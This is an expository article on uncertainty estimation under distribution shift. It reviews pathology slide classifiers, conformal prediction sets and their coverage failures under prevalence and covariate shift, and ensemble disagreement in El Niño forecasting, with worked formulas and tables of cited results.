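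| | Patients | Accuracy without thresholds | Accuracy, high-confidence | AUC without thresholds | AUC, high-confidence | AUC, low-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPTAC | 416 | 85.3% | 97.5% | 93% | 99% | 75% at best |
| Mayo Clinic | 186 | 94.1% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 94% |

About a quarter of predictions were low-confidence. The share varied with the number of training slides, from 0% to 34% of patients in CPTAC and from 5% to 29% at the Mayo Clinic. The perfect score at the Mayo Clinic is therefore based on at most 176 patients. If the true error rate were 1%, a group of that size would still have no errors about one time in six.

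The improvement in accuracy may not come from referral alone. The network was trained only on areas that pathologists had marked as tumour, but the outside tests used whole slides, including healthy lung. The standard network averaged its predictions over all the tiles, whereas the version with thresholds dropped the doubtful ones. This probably improved the predictions for some patients by excluding irrelevant tissue. Still, the low AUC among low-confidence patients in CPTAC shows that the slide limit did pick out harder cases.

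Dolezal and colleagues also applied the frozen thresholds to tumours from other organs. Without thresholds, a network correctly classified 76.3% of 2,456 adenocarcinomas from organs such as the breast and colon. With thresholds, it classified 59.4% of them, with 95.2% accuracy. Another 4,015 tumours belonged to neither of the types the network could diagnose, so any diagnosis would have been wrong. The thresholds excluded 78.5% of these diagnoses, a much higher share than for lung cancers, but 862 slides still received a confident wrong diagnosis. All these slides came from the same collection as the training data, so they test a change of organ more than a change of laboratory.

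### Combining a thousand tiles

Averaging over many tiles helps only if their errors differ. Suppose the errors of n tiles each have a standard deviation σ, and any two have a correlation ρ. The error of their average then has a standard deviation of

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n).

If tile errors are independent, averaging 1,000 tiles with σ = 0.3 gives a standard error of about 0.01. With a correlation of only 0.1 between tiles, the standard error is 0.095, and adding more tiles barely lowers it. A new scanner can cause correlated errors by changing the colours of every tile, whereas a fold in the tissue spoils only a few. Dolezal and colleagues tried to limit this problem by standardising the stain colours before the network processed the tiles.

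The slide uncertainty in their method is an average of tile uncertainties, so it doesn't shrink as the number of tiles grows. It can be used to rank slides for review, but not as a margin of error for the slide's prediction.

Relying on the most confident tiles also doesn't suit every task. In *Benchmarking Common Uncertainty Estimation Methods with Histopathological Images under Domain Shift*, Mehrtens, Kurz and colleagues (2023) tried to predict microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of bowel cancers, from slides. No one had marked which tiles showed the feature, so they gave every tumour tile the label of its whole slide. On 60 slides from two hospitals that had supplied no training slides, averaging the most confident 1% of tile scores gave an AUC of 62%, while a method that learns how much weight to give each tile reached 72%. With the second method, referring uncertain slides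 increased accuracy, and an ensemble did better than a single network, but Monte Carlo dropout did not.

### Whether ensembles beat cheaper methods

Mehrtens and colleagues make their main comparison on individual tiles. They train and test networks to detect breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, using 50 slides from five Dutch clinics. In the test they call a strong shift, the training slides all came from one scanner and the test slides came from two others.

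The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on tumour tiles and accuracy on healthy tiles. A network can't score well on this measure just by calling every tile healthy.

| | Balanced accuracy, familiar scanner | Balanced accuracy, new scanners | Calibration error, familiar scanner | Calibration error, new scanners | Average over all referral rates, new scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
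| Plain network | 80.2% | 74.0% | 0.018 | 0.038 | 94.0% |
| Deep ensemble of five | 81.3% | 79.4% | 0.014 | 0.039 | 96.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 79.5% | 73.5% | 0.014 | 0.047 | 96.1% |
| Test-time augmentation | 81.1% | 73.2% | 0.016 | 0.058 | 96.1% |
| Variational inference | 79.1% | 69.6% | 0.017 | 0.049 | 96.4% |

The last column pools the tiles of all slides. Some of the new slides contained an unusual amount of tumour, which is easy to recognise, so the column's figures are useful only for comparing methods with each other.

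On the new scanners, the ensemble was five to six points more accurate than the plain network, dropout or test-time augmentation. Its advantage in selective prediction was much smaller, at only 0.3 points over dropout. It was no better calibrated than the plain network, and every method's calibration error more than doubled.

Even the ensemble's advantage in accuracy disappeared in another test, where the new clinics used a scanner that was also in the training data. Its balanced accuracy was 68.6%, compared with 69.6% for the plain network. Mehrtens and colleagues call this a weak shift, but the plain network lost 16 points under it and only 6 under the strong one. The tests used different slides, so the two drops aren't strictly comparable, but accuracy can clearly fall at new clinics even when the scanner is familiar. When the researchers left out each clinic in turn, the ranking of the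 methods kept changing. They still recommend ensembles as the most consistent choice.

Ensembles also had a small advantage or none in other comparisons. Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2022), in *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology*, tested models on slides from another medical centre and on a rarer subtype of cancer. Uncertainty estimates detected 70–90% of wrong predictions, and deep ensembles did best, closely followed by test-time augmentation.

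Linmans, van der Laak and Litjens (2020), in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology Using Multi-Head Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether uncertainty rises on unfamiliar tissue. They trained networks to find breast cancer in lymph nodes, then tested them on lymph nodes with lymphoma, a different cancer. Using uncertainty to tell the two kinds of tissue apart gave an AUC of 84.2% for a plain network, 86.8% for an ensemble of ten and 88.3% for dropout. A single network with several output branches reached 91.7% and needed far less computation than the ensemble, although the error margins were wide. The group later extended this work to whole slides of breast and prostate tissue. *Are We Ready for OOD Detection in DP* (2024) criticises some tests in this field as too easy because they require networks to distinguish tissues as different as prostate and colon.

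None of the methods protects against wrong labels. When Mehrtens and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels at random, accuracy on correctly labelled test tiles fell only from about 98% to 96%, but the calibration error rose from 0.018 to 0.268 for the plain network and from 0.015 to 0.270 for the ensemble. The networks had probably become underconfident, because a training label was right only about 75% of the time. The ensemble probably did no better because all its members had learned from the same labels. In practice, labelling mistakes are more likely at the edge of a tumour. Flipping a quarter of the labels in that region raised the calibration error to about 0.046 for both the plain network and the ensemble.

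### What a fixed limit can cost

For a fixed limit to work elsewhere, the level of uncertainty must respond to the shift as well as rank errors correctly. Researchers measured this in a related task, using gene activity to predict the organ where a cancer began. They trained networks on 8,202 samples of 32 cancer types and tested them on samples from tumours that had spread and from other collections. Accuracy on cancer types the networks had learned fell from 97% to between 80% and 82%.

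The researchers then calculated how much accuracy a clinic would lose by keeping its original uncertainty limit on new data. For each target accuracy between 97.5% and 99%, they found the limit that achieved it on familiar data, applied that limit to the new data and recorded the drop. The average drop was 9.2 points for a plain network and 4.3 points for a dropout network constrained to keep changes in its output roughly proportional to changes in its input. A clinic that expected 98.5% accuracy would get about 89% with the plain network or 94% with the constrained one. Part of the loss was unavoidable because the new data included cancer types that were absent from training.

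All the networks scored between 93.3% and 93.7% on a standard measure that combines accuracy and ranking. But on the new data, the plain network had a calibration error of 0.16, compared with 0.05 for the constrained one. The standard measure alone would not have shown this difference, which mattered most for a fixed limit.

More recent slide studies show the same risk with plain probability cutoffs. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry* (2025), a network with a 50% cutoff detected 91.4% of cancers at its home laboratory and 93.5% and 89.9% at two others. But in *Detection of basal cell carcinoma on whole-slide images from Mohs micrographic surgery* (2026), the share of cancers that a skin-cancer network detected fell from 99.1% at home to 87.8% in Helsinki and 80.7% at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands.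 The network cleared 99.0% of healthy slides at Radboud, up from 93.9% at home, so a lower cutoff might have recovered some of the missed cancers.

### Pathology foundation models

Pathology has since moved to foundation models. A small network combines a foundation model's outputs for all the tiles in a slide into one answer. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* (2025) reports that these models perform better and transfer better to new data. It also warns about testing a foundation model on slides from the institutions where it was trained, since it may already have learned from those slides.

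Pathology foundation models from different developers can be combined into a new kind of ensemble. Unlike the components of an ordinary deep ensemble, they can differ in both design and training data, so they may be less likely to make the same mistakes. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning*, Tchokponhoue, Idri and colleagues (2026) combine several frozen foundation models and estimate uncertainty from how well they agree. They report that this reliably flags likely failures on both familiar and shifted data. Their method also trains the components to match one another, which could be a weakness because the components may then agree even when they are wrong.

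*When Foundation Models Disagree* (2026) compares both the models' answers and the parts of a slide that support them, since two models can reach the same diagnosis from conflicting evidence. The paper reports that this kind of disagreement is a strong sign of uncertainty, but notes that a clinic that needs literal probabilities may still have to correct the estimates afterwards. The chest X-ray results showed that such a correction may not help at another hospital.

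Both studies are preprints that test their own methods. Their results are promising for using ensembles of different foundation models to rank slides, but they don't overturn the older evidence that calibration and fixed limits can fail in a new laboratory. *Enhancing liver fibrosis measurement* (2026) reports a similar pattern with ordinary networks. Its ensemble, which outlines scar tissue in liver biopsies, became less accurate on a group of patients whose slides had different staining, although its maps of uncertain areas remained informative.

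### Why referral worked better than in eye screening

In the RETINA benchmark, most networks became worse at separating sick patients from healthy ones in India as they referred more photographs, but the lung-cancer networks improved with referral at outside hospitals. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

The number of tiles per slide probably helped. A typical slide had about 1,200 tiles in CPTAC and 2,300 at the Mayo Clinic, so the network could discard many and still have enough for a diagnosis. The RETINA networks made only one prediction per photograph, so discarding it left no diagnosis.

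Choosing the threshold without outside data makes the lung-cancer result more credible, but it doesn't explain why referral worked. RETINA tested every possible referral rate, so a better threshold could not have prevented the fall in AUC. The thyroid rule's limits were also fixed in advance, but it missed its target for biopsies.

The diagnosis itself may matter more. The two lung cancers are well-defined diseases, and pathologists can use additional stains to settle doubtful cases. Diabetic retinopathy gets worse gradually, so many patients fall close to any line between "mild" and "moderate". The training data also contained nearly equal numbers of the two cancers. When Dolezal and colleagues made one type three times as common as the other, the thresholds still helped if there were at least 200 training slides. At ten to one, the thresholds no longer helped, possibly because the rarer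 type had at most 26 slides. Many screening programmes have few sick patients, so they are closer to this unbalanced case.

Diagnoses with many possible answers are harder still. *Hetairos is a histology-based artificial intelligence model* (2026) describes a network that predicts subtypes of brain tumour. On 1,796 slides from outside hospitals, its first choice was correct for 68%, and its first three choices included the correct subtype for 84%. To match the lung-cancer network's 97.5% accuracy, it would have to leave at least 30% of slides unanswered, even if its uncertainty were higher for every wrong answer than for every correct one.

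## Prediction sets with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction, the method behind the answer sets in the eye-disease benchmark, can report two diagnoses when a network gives them similar probabilities. The user chooses how often the sets should contain the correct answer. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered the method in the 1990s. It works with any model, even a poor one, and the network's probabilities don't have to be correct. But new cases must resemble the old ones, and distribution shift violates that condition.

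### From ten scores to a set

The usual version, split conformal prediction, leaves the trained network unchanged. It needs some labelled cases that played no part in training, called calibration cases, and has three steps:

1. Score each calibration case by how badly the true answer fits. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, give a common example, which is 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the true answer.
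2. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take number r = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold q. Here α is the failure rate the user accepts, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
3. For a new case, calculate the score of every possible answer and return all answers that score q or less.

Suppose a network classifies skin lesions as "mole", "melanoma" or "other", and a clinic wants the sets to contain the truth 80% of the time. Ten calibration images have these scores:

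0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.26, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60, 0.85.

Then r = ⌈11 × 0.8⌉ = 9 and q = 0.60, so a set includes every answer with a probability of at least 40%. If a new image has probabilities of 90%, 7% and 3%, the set contains only "mole". With 50%, 42% and 8%, it contains "mole" and "melanoma". With 38%, 35% and 27%, it is empty, even though the network is least sure about this image.

The n + 1 accounts for the new case. If the new image comes from the same source as the other ten, the score of its true answer is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the ranking. The set contains the true answer if that score is among the nine smallest, which happens with probability 9/11, or 82%. Using the eighth score as the threshold would give only 73%. For a target of 95%, r would be 11, but there are only ten scores, so the threshold is infinite and every set contains all three answers.

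### What the guarantee leaves out

For a new case with input X and true answer Y, the guarantee is

P(Y is in the set for X) ≥ 1 − α.

If no two scores are equal, coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The guarantee requires only exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case would be equally probable in any order. Independent draws from a single population satisfy this condition.

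The guaranteed probability is an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular clinic's coverage can be lower. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu note that a user with few calibration cases may aim for 90% coverage and get about 85%. The standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets is about three percentage points with 100 cases and about one with 1,000.

The coverage guarantee is also an average over patients. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) gives the example of a skin clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. Sets that cover 92% of the white patients and only 62% of the black patients still meet a 90% target. In the paper's test on seven kinds of skin lesion, the sets met the overall target but covered common moles too often and every other kind, including melanoma, too rarely.

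Coverage can also depend on the size of the set. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) tested several versions of the method on 17,778 small images of organs. Two versions covered 93% of the images overall, but each produced only ten sets with more than one answer, which are the sets a doctor would be most likely to look at. The correct answer was in six of the ten sets from one version and four of the ten from the other.

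The guarantee does not ensure that the sets are useful. With two possible answers and a 90% target, a method could return only the right answer for 80% of patients, both answers for 10% and only the wrong answer for 10%. But as Mehrtens and colleagues point out, a method could also reach 90% by returning both answers for 90% of patients and only the wrong answer for the rest.

### How a change in prevalence breaks it

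Suppose a hospital's sets contain the truth for 95% of healthy patients and 70% of diseased ones. If a share π of its patients are diseased, coverage is

0.95 × (1 − π) + 0.70 × π.

At a prevalence of 20%, coverage is 90%, as guaranteed. At a prevalence of 60%, each image still gets the same probabilities and the same prediction set, but coverage falls to 80%, so the share of patients whose set omits their true diagnosis doubles from 10% to 20%.

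If the hospital knows the new prevalence, it can reweight its calibration cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, give each case the weight

w(y) = share of answer y in the new data / share of answer y in the old data.

In the example, diseased calibration cases would get a weight of 3 and healthy ones 0.5. The hospital would then take the threshold from the weighted scores.

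A hospital that doesn't know its new prevalence can estimate it from unlabelled images, as long as images of diseased patients and images of healthy patients each look the same as before. Suppose the network detects 90% of diseased patients and raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy ones. If it labels 58% of patients at the new hospital as diseased, the prevalence there must be (0.58 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 60%. But if the new scanner raised the false-alarm rate to 50% and the prevalence was still 20%, the network would also label 58% of patients as diseased, and the hospital would correct for a prevalence shift that hadn't happened.

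Another option is to calibrate separately for each answer, so that the sets cover 90% of healthy patients and 90% of diseased ones. Overall coverage is then 90% at any prevalence. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) notes that methods of this kind can make sets more robust to prevalence shift, although researchers developed them for other purposes. Each answer needs its own calibration cases, however. With a 90% target and fewer than nine diseased cases, the threshold for "diseased" is infinite, so every set includes that answer.

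### What happened on medical data

Mehrtens and colleagues tested both kinds of shift on tiles from the lymph-node slides described in the previous section. They trained five networks on slides from three clinics and calibrated them on 1,000 tiles. Their method adds answers to the prediction set, most probable first, until their combined probability reaches a fitted threshold. They tried coverage targets from about 97.6%, the networks' accuracy, to 100%.

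The sets met these targets on familiar slides but missed them on slides from two other clinics. They also fell short when the researchers resampled the familiar tiles to change the share of tumour, which confirms the calculation above on real images. The researchers plot the shortfalls but don't state their size. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled tiles from the new clinics restored coverage. This is the most dependable repair, but it needs new labels for every clinic, and the researchers ask whether a hospital with that many labels should use them to improve the network instead.

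Recalibration also restores only average coverage. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) used a mix of 90% ordinary photographs and 10% damaged ones. Standard prediction sets covered 90% of the images overall, but less than 90% of those on which the network was unreliable, as judged by its performance on the 50 most similar images.

Eniolade (2026) found a much larger drop in coverage in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*. This study of chronic kidney disease used tables of patient records, not images, and none of its five models is a deep network. They are logistic regression, a random forest, XGBoost (which combines many decision trees), a support vector machine and naive Bayes. Eniolade trained them on records from a hospital in India, where 62.5% of the 400 patients had the disease,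 and calibrated the prediction sets on 60 of those patients. The target coverage was 90%. Coverage was 80–98% on the remaining Indian test patients, but only 21–25% on 97 patients from a Boston hospital, 23.7% of whom had the disease.

Prevalence shift explains little of this collapse. The random forest's prediction sets left out the true label for only two of the 61 Indian test patients. Even if both were among the 23 healthy patients, the sets covered 91% of that group, so on these figures a different mix of sick and healthy patients couldn't have pushed coverage below 90%.

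Seven of the 24 measurements were missing in Boston, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian patients. AUC fell from 100% to between 48% and 58%, so the models could hardly tell sick patients from healthy ones. This is odd because Eniolade calculated the Boston diagnoses largely from blood creatinine, which was also a model input. Either the filled-in values outweighed creatinine, or the two hospitals recorded some measurements differently. With logistic regression, every set in Boston contained one answer, and 23 of the 97 were right. Predicting disease for every patient would also have been right 23 times, since 23 patients had the disease.

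Eniolade rightly describes the Boston data as a stress test, not a clinical validation. The figures show that coverage can collapse, but a hospital can't use them to estimate how much coverage it would lose.

*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller losses of coverage in a more realistic test. The researchers predicted deaths in intensive care from 106,488 records at 82 hospitals, calibrating at some hospitals and testing at others. They split patients by whether their records included a particular measurement. Across three models, one of them a small neural network, coverage in the group with the larger error missed the 90% target by 3 to 4 percentage points on average.

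Calibrating the two groups separately reduced this error by 0.3 to 1.9 points across the pooled test hospitals. In separate evaluations of each hospital, the improvement was smaller for all three models, and one model's error increased. Good pooled coverage doesn't guarantee good coverage at any one hospital, because 85% at one and 95% at another average to 90%.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

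For covariate shift, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, weight each calibration case by how much more common its input is in the new data:

w(x) = density of x in the new data / density of x in the old data.

For a new input x, calibration case i gets the share

p_i = w(x_i) / (Σ_j w(x_j) + w(x)).

The remaining share, w(x) / (Σ_j w(x_j) + w(x)), goes to an infinite score. The threshold is the smallest score at which the cumulative share reaches 1 − α. If the ratio is correct and P(y|x) hasn't changed, the original guarantee holds again.

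In the skin example, suppose the two images with the highest scores, 0.60 and 0.85, came from a phone camera. Phone images are more common at the new clinic, so they get a weight of 4 and the others a weight of 1. The total weight for a new phone image is 20, with 8 from the non-phone images, 8 from the two earlier phone images and 4 from the new image. The accumulated share of this weight is 40% at a score of 0.45, 60% at 0.60 and 80% at 0.85. The threshold therefore rises from 0.60 to 0.85, and the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 15%.

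Weighting also makes the calibration set effectively smaller. A common estimate of its effective size is

(Σ_i w(x_i))² / Σ_i w(x_i)²,

which is 16² / 40, or 6.4 images instead of ten. With fewer effective cases, coverage varies more from one calibration set to another.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with five input variables. In 5,000 repetitions with a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases without a shift and 82.2% under a shift. Weighting by the true ratio raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%, and weighting by an estimated ratio raised it to 91.0%.

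To estimate the ratio, they trained a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones, which doesn't require diagnoses. If it gives an input a probability p of being new, the estimated weight is p / (1 − p), up to a constant factor that cancels out. When p is close to 1, a small change in p changes the weight a lot. A probability of 99% gives a weight of 99, while 99.9% gives 999. To tell these apart, the classifier would need training data with enough old cases similar to the input, but for an unusual input there are few or none. In about 2% of cases, one of the researchers' classifiers, a random forest, gave a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so they capped the probability at 99%.

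Underestimating the ratio removes the protection where patients need it most. In the skin example, any new image with a weight above 4 puts more than 20% of the total weight on the infinite score, so the clinic gets all three answers, which is right for an image unlike any in the calibration set. If the classifier wrongly gives such an image a weight of 1, the clinic gets a smaller set without any warning.

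Medical images have thousands of pixels instead of five variables, and Tibshirani and colleagues acknowledge that density ratios are hard to estimate in high dimensions. If a new scanner leaves a trace in every image, a classifier can perfectly separate the two hospitals' images. The old data then contain no images like the new ones, and reweighting cannot make up for their absence.

### A bound on lost coverage

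Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, don't assume any particular kind of shift. They prove a limit on how much coverage a shift can cost:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ_i w_i d_i / (1 + Σ_i w_i).

The weights w_i lie between 0 and 1, and the user chooses them in advance. Ordinary conformal prediction sets them all to 1. The term d_i measures how much the distribution of the data changes when calibration case i and the new case swap places. It is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the cases are independent, d_i is at most 2δ_i − δ_i², where δ_i is the total variation distance between the distributions that case i and the new case came from.

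The bound is often too loose to help a hospital. In the earlier example, where prevalence rose from 20% to 60%, δ is 0.40 and d is at most 0.64. With many calibration cases, the bound guarantees coverage of only about 26%, while actual coverage was 80%. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) gives a simpler bound that subtracts δ itself and guarantees 50%, and notes that the distance is impractical to estimate without knowing the two densities. The distance depends on diagnoses as well as inputs, so a hospital without new diagnoses can't calculate it.

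Tighter bounds compare only the distributions of the scores. Barber and colleagues prove one in which changes in the images matter only if they affect the scores. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative curves. In one of its examples, the older bound can't guarantee any coverage, while the new one lets researchers design intervals with 90% coverage. But computing the scores of true answers still requires labels.

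The bound is more useful as a guide to choosing weights. If data drift gradually, a user can give recent cases more weight, for example by reducing the weight by a fixed factor for each step back in time. On records of Australian electricity use, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while the coverage of Barber and colleagues' intervals stayed close to it. Choosing weights this way requires a reasonable belief about which old cases resemble the new one, but no density ratio. The weighting again shrinks the effective calibration set, which often widens the intervals. At the extreme, setting all weights to zero reduces the bound on lost coverage to zero but makes every interval infinitely wide.

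### Calibrating on the network's own answers

A hospital with unlabelled images could also let the network label them and calibrate on those pseudo-labels. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, analyse this approach. The network's preferred answer always has the lowest score, so treating it as the truth makes the threshold too strict. In their version, sets contain one answer or none, barring ties, and coverage can't exceed the network's accuracy. They prove that

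coverage ≥ 1 − α − L − Kρ.

L is the network's average loss on familiar data, where each error counts in full and each narrowly correct answer counts in part. K is the limit on how fast the network's scores can change with the input, and ρ measures how far the images of each class have moved. The result assumes that prevalence hasn't changed, which a hospital would have to know from another source.

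To make the threshold less strict, the researchers replace the pseudo-label with a random answer whenever the network's entropy is above a limit. They choose this limit using labelled data from the original source. The table shows coverage for a target of 80%, with the average number of answers per set in brackets. The test images are handwritten digits and photographs in 100 classes, which the researchers altered by adding noise and changing their appearance.

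| | Original threshold | Pseudo-labels | Pseudo-labels with random answers | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, mild shift | 72% (0.73) | 78% (0.80) | 90% (0.97) | 80% (0.81) |
| Digits, strong shift | 24% (0.41) | 33% (0.80) | 53% (2.27) | 80% (5.52) |
| Photographs, mild shift | 75% (4.52) | 42% (0.80) | 93% (15.23) | 80% (5.76) |
| Photographs, strong shift | 56% (5.01) | 26% (0.81) | 86% (24.56) | 80% (17.05) |

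Plain pseudo-labels helped a little with digits but did much worse than the original threshold with photographs, where the network was less accurate. Random answers raised coverage in every row, but coverage was still far below 80% under the strong shift in digits. For mildly changed photographs, random answers produced sets nearly three times as large as those from calibration on true labels. The study didn't test medical images.

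### Whether falling coverage is a useful alarm

Eniolade argues that conformal prediction is also useful as a monitor, because a fall in coverage from 97% to 22% immediately shows the operator that the model is outside its valid domain. But coverage is the share of prediction sets that contain the true answer, so the operator can measure it only after obtaining true diagnoses, which the operator could also use to check the model's accuracy directly.

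A large fall in coverage shows up quickly once labels arrive. The chance that five or fewer of ten sets contain the true diagnosis is about 0.2% if coverage is 90%, and about 99% if it is 22%. So ten confirmed diagnoses would have been enough to detect the kidney models' failure. To have an 80% chance of noticing a smaller fall, from 90% to 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a hospital would need about 70 diagnoses.

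Set size can be measured without labels, but sets don't necessarily grow on unfamiliar data. In the kidney study, XGBoost's sets shrank from an average of 0.97 answers to 0.47 when coverage collapsed, and the other four models' averages changed by less than 0.2. The digit sets in the table also shrank as the shift got stronger, from 0.73 answers to 0.41, while coverage with the original threshold fell from 72% to 24%.

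Sets can shrink because they include only answers whose probability reaches a threshold. With probabilities of 38%, 35% and 27%, the skin network's set was empty because the threshold was 40%. After reweighting, the threshold was 15%, and the set for the same image would have included all three answers. Greater uncertainty can therefore lead to empty sets or large ones, depending on the threshold and the kind of score. The average set size can hide both, since an empty set and a set of two answers average to one.

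A hospital should therefore track the shares of empty, single-answer and larger sets separately. For XGBoost, the share of empty sets rose from about 3% in India to 53% in Boston, a clear warning sign that would have been visible without any new diagnoses. But this check would have missed logistic regression's failure, because it gave every Boston patient exactly one answer and was wrong about three-quarters of them. The check would also miss a pure concept shift, as would any other estimate based on inputs alone.

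## Forecasting El Niño in a warming climate

Every few years, the water in the central and eastern tropical Pacific becomes unusually warm for a time, which is called El Niño. Its cold counterpart is La Niña, and the periods in between are neutral. These swings change rainfall and temperature across much of the world, so farmers and governments want to know about them months ahead.

Official forecasts give probabilities. In October 2026, when an El Niño had already begun, the Climate Prediction Center's *El Niño/Southern Oscillation (ENSO) Diagnostic Discussion* (2026) put the chance of a record event in October–December at 83%, with records going back to 1950. A month later the chance was down to about 60%, according to Financial Express' *How could the ongoing El Nino become the strongest in 76 years?*

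McAfee and Barnes tested how well neural networks can estimate the uncertainty of El Niño forecasts as the climate warms. Their work appeared as a preprint in December 2025 and then in the journal *Machine Learning: Earth*.

### One hundred simulated histories

McAfee and Barnes ran a perfect-model test on a public archive of 100 runs of one climate model, CESM2. Each run covers 1850 to 2100, with historical greenhouse gases until 2014 and a high-emission scenario afterwards. The runs start from different conditions, so their El Niños fall in different years. The researchers trained networks on 20 runs, used five more to choose settings and tested on another 25.

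Each network receives nine maps, which show the sea-surface temperature, the heat in the top 300 metres of ocean and the east–west force of the wind on the water for each of the last three months. The deeper heat is useful because, according to the Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO* (2026), it peaks before and during the early stages of an El Niño. For each of the next 24 months, the network outputs the probabilities of four classes: La Niña, cold neutral, warm neutral and El Niño. The classes divide an index of tropical Pacific temperatures into quarters, so a random guess is right about 25% of the time.

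McAfee and Barnes trained three ensembles of 100 networks each. The first learned from the simulated years 1850–1949, the second from 1850–2024 and the third from 1850–2098. All three made forecasts for the whole period up to 2098 in the test runs.

Before training, the researchers removed the average warming by subtracting the mean of all 100 runs for each month and place. If the runs are on average 3 °C warmer in 2080 than in the 19th century and one run is 4 °C warmer, only the extra 1 °C reaches the network. A check of average inputs would therefore show almost no change, but their variability still shifts. In the later decades, sea-surface temperatures vary more in the eastern tropical Pacific and less in the western part, and the heat in the upper ocean varies much more in both.

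### Uncertainty in familiar years

In the test runs for 1850–1949, the uncertainty estimates varied in sensible ways. The aleatoric estimate, the average entropy of the 100 networks' predictions, rose for forecasts further ahead and for those that span the northern spring. It was highest when the Pacific started out neutral. The change from El Niño to La Niña is known to be easier to predict than the reverse, and the estimate was accordingly lower for forecasts more than a year ahead that started from El Niño than for those that started from La Niña. Even two years ahead, the ensembles were right at least 34.9% of the time.

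Disagreement among the networks, measured as the variance of their probabilities, was largest in the ensemble trained on data up to 1949 and smallest in the one trained on data up to 2098. An estimate of epistemic uncertainty should shrink as the training data grow.

### Error and disagreement after 2040

The networks' average error began to grow in the early to middle 21st century. McAfee and Barnes measured it with the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a network gave to the class that occurred. Disagreement among the networks started to rise around 2040 for forecasts at every range. Both increases were larger in the ensembles trained on data up to 1949 and up to 2024, which did not include the later climate. The third ensemble also got worse, probably because the later climate made up only a small part of its training data.

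The aleatoric estimate was much less informative. It rose for forecasts up to about six months ahead but fell beyond about ten months, so the networks' predictions became slightly more confident as they got worse. Averaged over all 24 months, the estimate barely changed. A forecaster relying on it alone would have had no warning that the climate now differed from the training data.

The researchers repeated the experiment with separate ensembles of ten networks for forecasts 1, 6, 12 and 18 months ahead. The main findings were the same, so they don't depend on training one network for all 24 months.

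### Why the aleatoric estimate missed the shift

A network learns to estimate randomness from what followed similar conditions in its training data. If a certain pattern of heat and wind led to El Niño half the time, the training loss is lowest when the network gives El Niño a probability of 50% for that pattern. But the loss contains no term for patterns absent from the training data, so training does not teach the network to be less certain about them. The network applies the same weights to an unfamiliar pattern and can produce a confident forecast.

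This explains why the uncertainty estimate need not rise, but not why it fell at long range. It may have fallen because strong anomalies (large departures from average conditions) made the future easier to predict in the training data. Anomalies are larger in the later climate, so a network that continues the old pattern would become more confident. McAfee and Barnes did not test this explanation.

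Another reason is mathematical. In long-range forecasts, the networks often give each of the four classes a probability close to 25%. If they all give exactly 25%, their average entropy is at its maximum of 2 bits and they don't disagree. If one network instead gives La Niña 40% and the other classes 20% each, while a second gives El Niño 40% and the others 20% each, their disagreement rises from 0 to 0.02 but their average entropy falls to 1.92 bits. Networks that start near 25% can only disagree by moving away from it, which lowers their entropy. This fits the study's test data, in which the two estimates rose and fell together at short range but moved in opposite directions at the longest ranges.

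### What disagreement measures

An ensemble's disagreement has an exact relation to its Brier score. Let p_ik be the probability that network i gives to class k, and let p̄_k be the average over all M networks. Let o_k be 1 for the class that occurs and 0 for the others. The error of one network on one class splits into two parts:

p_ik − o_k = (p_ik − p̄_k) + (p̄_k − o_k).

The first part is the network's distance from the ensemble, and the second is the ensemble's own error. Squaring both sides gives the squares of the two parts plus twice their product:

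(p_ik − o_k)² = (p_ik − p̄_k)² + (p̄_k − o_k)² + 2(p_ik − p̄_k)(p̄_k − o_k).

When we average over the networks, the last term disappears, because the distances from an average always add up to zero. Summing over the classes then gives

average Brier score of the networks − Brier score of the ensemble = (1/M) Σ_i Σ_k (p_ik − p̄_k)².

The right side is the variance among the networks. It doesn't contain o_k, so one can calculate it before knowing the outcome.

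Suppose there are two possible outcomes, A and not-A, and two networks give A probabilities of 90% and 50%. The ensemble gives it 70%.

| | Score of first network | Score of second network | Average of the two | Score of ensemble | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A occurs | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
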